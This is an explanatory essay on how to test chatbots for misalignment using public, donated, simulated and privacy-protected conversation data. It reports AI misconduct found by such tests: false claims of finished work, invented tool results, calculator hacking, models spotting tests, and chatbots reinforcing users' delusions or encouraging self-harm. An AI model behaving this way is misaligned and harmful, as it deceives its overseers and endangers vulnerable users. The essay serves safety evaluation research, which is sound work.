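Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They ran their usual graders on the replies and compared the results with the rates in real use. On average, the WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44, while estimates from recent private logs were off by a factor of 1.75. If the true rate were 50 per 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 20 or 122 from WildChat and about 29 or 88 from private logs.

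That is a surprisingly small loss for conversations two or three years old, and it would often be good enough to separate common faults from rare ones. A regression test has the harder task of telling which of two models is worse. Comparisons using WildChat identified the better model 63.9% of the time. That is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though every model answered prompts from the same public collection, which should have cancelled out many errors. With private logs, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases of disallowed content, or 74%, though that figure covers fewer categories.

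Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give a second account of this work in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog. Their figures differ slightly because they added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. They also list 19 categories instead of 20, leaving out the one for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In their analysis, 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

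WildChat conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as real use did, a more encouraging result than these averages. People wrote those conversations before the fault existed, so old conversations can expose a new fault if they contain the kind of request that triggers it.

Public conversations often don't contain the requests that would expose a fault involving tools or long tasks. For the six categories that seemed most relevant to agents, including invented tool results and false claims to have finished the work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger than for the rest. This can't be the typical gap. An error factor is never below 1, so an average 37 times larger must be at least 37, yet they put the average for the eight misalignment categories at 3.6, and six of those eight are agent-related. Perhaps they calculated the two averages differently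 and a few very large errors account for most of the larger one. WildChat is clearly worse for agents, but how much worse is uncertain.

The conversations are also short, which is another reason for caution. About 67% of Sheahan and Carroll's sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A fault that appears only after forty messages is very unlikely to show up in such a sample.

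### The agreement with Petri

Public conversations also let one company test another's models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They did not give the judge OpenAI's list of categories, because companies differ on what counts as misaligned.

They then compared the ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for synthetic audits. In a Petri audit, one model generates long conversations and situations meant to provoke another into deception, resistance to oversight or other serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way. The rank correlation was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order.

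This is odd because a request for help with a short story has little in common with an invented plot to escape human control. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations without choosing between them. Everyday replies may reflect a general tendency to behave well that extends to dangerous situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failings, such as making things up or going along with bad requests, in which case neither ranking provides much evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

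The models' ages may also explain part of the agreement. If companies' newer models generally do better on both tests, the two rankings will agree even if the tests measure different things. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative, as would splitting Petri's score into everyday and serious failings.

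An OpenAI model may also rate other OpenAI models too highly. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could share this bias.

### Conversations that people donate

The simplest way to donate a conversation is to publish it. ShareGPT began as a browser extension that let people share ChatGPT conversations through public links, and researchers collected many of those conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes that collection as useful but limited in scale. People presumably share conversations that impressed or amused them, so such a collection is a poor guide to how often a model fails.

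Complete histories avoid this problem because donors hand over dull conversations as well as striking ones. ChatGPT users can export their entire history, and several research groups now ask volunteers for the file. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used histories that volunteers obtained under the GDPR's right of access. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other collections. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a data company that pays people who opt in.

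In the largest of these studies, *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their full chat histories, which came to 202,590 conversations. Of these, 15,555 were about health. A grader found a high-risk reply in 21 to 26% of the health conversations, depending on the country.

The researchers then gave the grader a profile of each person based on their earlier conversations. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and the grader now rated about a quarter of the previously safe conversations as unsafe. Advice to fast is harmless for most adults but may be dangerous for someone who mentioned an ulcer three weeks earlier. A replay that draws single conversations at random, without the user's history, can't detect this kind of fault. Some of the increase may come from the grader, since a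 model that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may be more likely to flag danger.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also report that the high-risk rate rose with each model generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The models were answering different questions from different periods, so the increase may not reflect safety regressions. People may have brought harder medical problems to the newer models. The researchers also scored each conversation by its worst reply, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. To find out whether the newer models are worse, someone would have to replay the same prefixes with each model.

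It is hard to know whether people who donate their conversations resemble other users. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) provides partial evidence. Researchers later asked 767 people who had donated their ChatGPT histories for records from another website. The 425 who agreed had used ChatGPT at nearly the same rate as the 342 who did not (medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day). But the comparison includes only people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories, and people who use a chatbot equally often can use it for very different purposes.

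### How large a donated panel would have to be

Two hundred thousand conversations sounds like enough for a regression test, since reliably detecting a rise from 10 to 20 bad replies per 100,000 takes about 235,000 from each model. But conversations from the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. If each person gives m conversations, the effective sample size is roughly

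N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of conversations and ρ measures how strongly failures cluster within one person's conversations. It is 0 if they don't cluster at all and 1 if each person's conversations all pass or all fail.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's donors gave about 162 conversations each. If ρ were only 0.01, their 202,590 conversations would be worth about 78,000 independent ones. A company would need about 3,800 such donors to get the equivalent of 235,000 independent conversations. If it asked each donor for only 20 recent conversations, it would need about 14,000 donors but less than half as many conversations in total. The second plan exposes less of each person's life, but it loses the long history that revealed the danger in the health advice.

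A company that pays thousands of people for other research could afford either. It couldn't use the existing panel, because *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the same donors, restricts outside access to academic researchers and prohibits commercial use. Donors can withdraw, and their names and contact details never leave their devices. A panel for safety tests could keep these privacy and withdrawal terms, but the company would need donors' permission to use their conversations to test commercial models.

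### Logs from people who were harmed

Volunteers can also supply cases that a random sample almost never contains. Williams and colleagues found that about 5 in every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in real use reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, so a random sample of 200,000 replies would include about ten.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, most of them while using GPT-4o. The researchers reached some of these people through a support group and others through journalists, and the users or their relatives provided the logs. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82 because a few were very long.

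The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest.

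The donors also supply information about what happened after the conversations, which ordinary logs don't contain. Journalists had checked some of the events, and the researchers interviewed many of the donors in a parallel study. A company that finds a strange conversation in its logs usually can't tell whether the user was ill, joking or writing a novel.

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm people. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so they had no comparison group for the 19 people. Their grader also made many mistakes on the most serious subject, violent thoughts towards others, where people confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages it flagged.

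Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, evidently used the same logs to study how delusional beliefs spread. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades over the conversation. The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, with a half-life of about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages had a half-life of 2.5 turns, and new delusional messages kept renewing it. On average, this effect roughly tripled the odds of another delusional message.

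If that is right, the earlier messages in these conversations would strongly push a new model toward bad responses, and a test that starts without them would miss the danger. But the evidence shows only that some messages tend to follow others. A conversation that stays on one strange subject would produce much the same pattern even if neither side influenced the other.

Such logs would make an excellent set of failures to test against, and the donors probably understand the purpose of such a set better than most people. But the 19 donors agreed to academic research, and Moore and colleagues will not release the full logs. A company would have to ask the donors for the logs itself, and some may not want to help the company they blame.

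### Users who don't exist

Nobody has to consent to the use of an invented conversation. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), researchers wrote 30 messages from an imaginary man, isolated and short of sleep, who gradually becomes psychotic. A clinical psychologist checked the script, and the researchers sent it to 15 models from four companies, one message a day in the same order. Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation at the last message instead of answering it.

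A fixed script gives every model the same test, and anyone can repeat it. But if a model persuades the man on day 5 to see a doctor, he still sends the scripted message for day 6. The script leaves out the chatbot's effect on the user, the part that Mehta and colleagues found to matter. A language model playing the man could react, but then each chatbot would have a different conversation, and the result would depend partly on how well that model plays a person in distress.

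Several recent comparisons suggest that invented users are useful for revealing faults but are a poor measure of how common those faults are. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite an earlier study with simulated patients, in which ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials (85%). Of the real conversations they studied about symptoms and existing illnesses, between 33 and 48% were rated high-risk. The two studies used different models and measures, and every simulated patient was ill, so the gap is only suggestive. However, an experiment with invented profiles showed that the same advice looks less safe when the grader knows the person's circumstances, and the donated histories later confirmed this.

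OpenAI's conflicting self-harm results from August 2026 fit the same pattern, since only the tests with simulated users showed a decline. Models also recognise invented scenarios as tests far more easily than replayed conversations. However, a simulated person asking about a headache would probably be harder to recognise as a test than an elaborate plot.

### Rewritten conversations

While a company has permission to hold the original conversations, it can check whether rewritten versions still work as tests by running several past models on both and comparing the scores. Suppose one model fails on 40% of the originals and 38% of the rewrites, while a better model fails on 25% of the originals and 36% of the rewrites. The rewrites are about as hard as the originals for the first model, but they barely distinguish the two models, so they are useless for a regression test.

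When language models rewrite a conversation, they tend to correct the spelling, finish the half-sentences and put the important fact near the beginning. If the old model failed because a frightened person mentioned an overdose only in passing, the rewritten version may no longer trigger the failure.

### Text with a mathematical privacy guarantee

A company can also train a generator on private conversations and have it write new ones. Ordinary training is risky, because the generator may reproduce a real person's words. Differential privacy limits this risk. It requires that the output be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data went into the procedure. Formally, let M be the procedure, which includes some randomness. For any two collections D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

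Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives more protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 means that including one user's conversations can make any output at most about 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the user's conversations were in the collection could raise that estimate to at most about 2.7% after reading everything the generator wrote. With an ε of 8, the estimate could in principle rise from 1% to 97%, so a company promises very little if it advertises differential privacy without stating ε.

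To train a generator with differential privacy, engineers limit how much any one person's text can change it at each step and add random noise. The privacy guarantee covers everything the generator later writes. Engineers often apply the limit to each conversation instead of each person, which is easier but gives a much weaker guarantee. If the guarantee is ε per conversation and someone has k conversations, that person's guarantee weakens to kε.

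This protection is a particular drawback for safety testing, because a procedure that hides any one person's influence will also tend to lose a situation that only five people in a million have described. The generated text is therefore a poor source for a failure set, though it may be a fair substitute for random-sample replay of common faults. A company could check whether it is by replaying current models on the generated conversations and comparing the results with rates it already knows, as OpenAI did with WildChat.

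### What outsiders can check

OpenAI could measure WildChat's errors only because it had private logs to compare with. An outside tester who uses WildChat on another company's model has to assume that the errors are similar. The errors may be larger, because ChatGPT's models produced the WildChat conversations. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behavior of other companies' models as accurately.

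Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average WildChat error for misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Anthropic's 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR gave outsiders some access to evidence from private logs. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, each group proposed its own study and wrote the questions for Claude. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording, then ran the questions on WildChat, where the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the text. The researchers then revised their questions, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed them before the company ran them on Claude users'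 conversations.

The trial runs on WildChat were only partly successful. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Nobody could read the Claude conversations to catch the mistakes. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because its wording had probably misled Claude. It also warns that a question that asks for a problem in every conversation will always get one, however trivial, so an outsider who asked "What did the chatbot do wrong?" would get an alarming but worthless answer.

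The contracts let Anthropic review the researchers' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules, and the researchers could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also released the aggregate results that each group received. But it chose groups it already knew and kept the final say over which results to share. It calls the process slow and expensive. The appendix says that the Claude Code sample came from people who allowed their data to be used to improve models, but does not mention this condition for the ordinary chats.

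In the pilot, METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release, which is close to a regression test, but users had already received the new model's replies. The same arrangement could support replay before a release. An outside group would write the grader's instructions, and the company would run the old and new models on private prefixes and return only the totals. The outside group would still have to trust that the company had drawn the sample at random, unless someone independent could watch the sampling.

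### The options side by side

| Source | Realism | Consent | Deletion | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent private logs | Best for everyday use | Often a default setting | Possible if the company tracks every copy | Only if the company allows it |
| WildChat | Real, but old, short and skewed | Explicit, and covers publication | Downloaded copies can't be recalled | Anyone can repeat the test |
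| Donated histories | Real and long, from unusual volunteers | Explicit, usually for research only | Donors can withdraw from a central copy | Approved researchers |
| Simulated users | Good for finding faults, poor for rates | None needed, unless real logs trained the simulator | Usually nothing to delete | Anyone, if the designers publish the test |
| Rewritten conversations | Keep the situation, may lose what caused the failure | Needed for the original | Unclear once the original is gone | Possible if nobody is recognisable |
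| Differentially private text | Fair for common requests, poor for rare ones | Still an issue for the conversations used in training | Can't remove one person without retraining | Possible with a small ε |
| Aggregate access to private logs | Same as private logs | Same as private logs | Published totals remain | Approved researchers, who can't read the text |

Donated histories are the only real conversations in the table that combine explicit consent, a workable right to withdraw and some outside checking. An independent institute could hold a panel of them and test each company's new models on it before release, so that no company could train on the conversations or choose which results to publish. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) tested a form for people donating questions they had asked a chatbot, which let some donors choose what to share, for what purpose, where to store it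 and for how long. The institute could offer similar choices. Once a year, each company could compare the panel's results with the rates in its own logs and publish the difference, as OpenAI did for WildChat.
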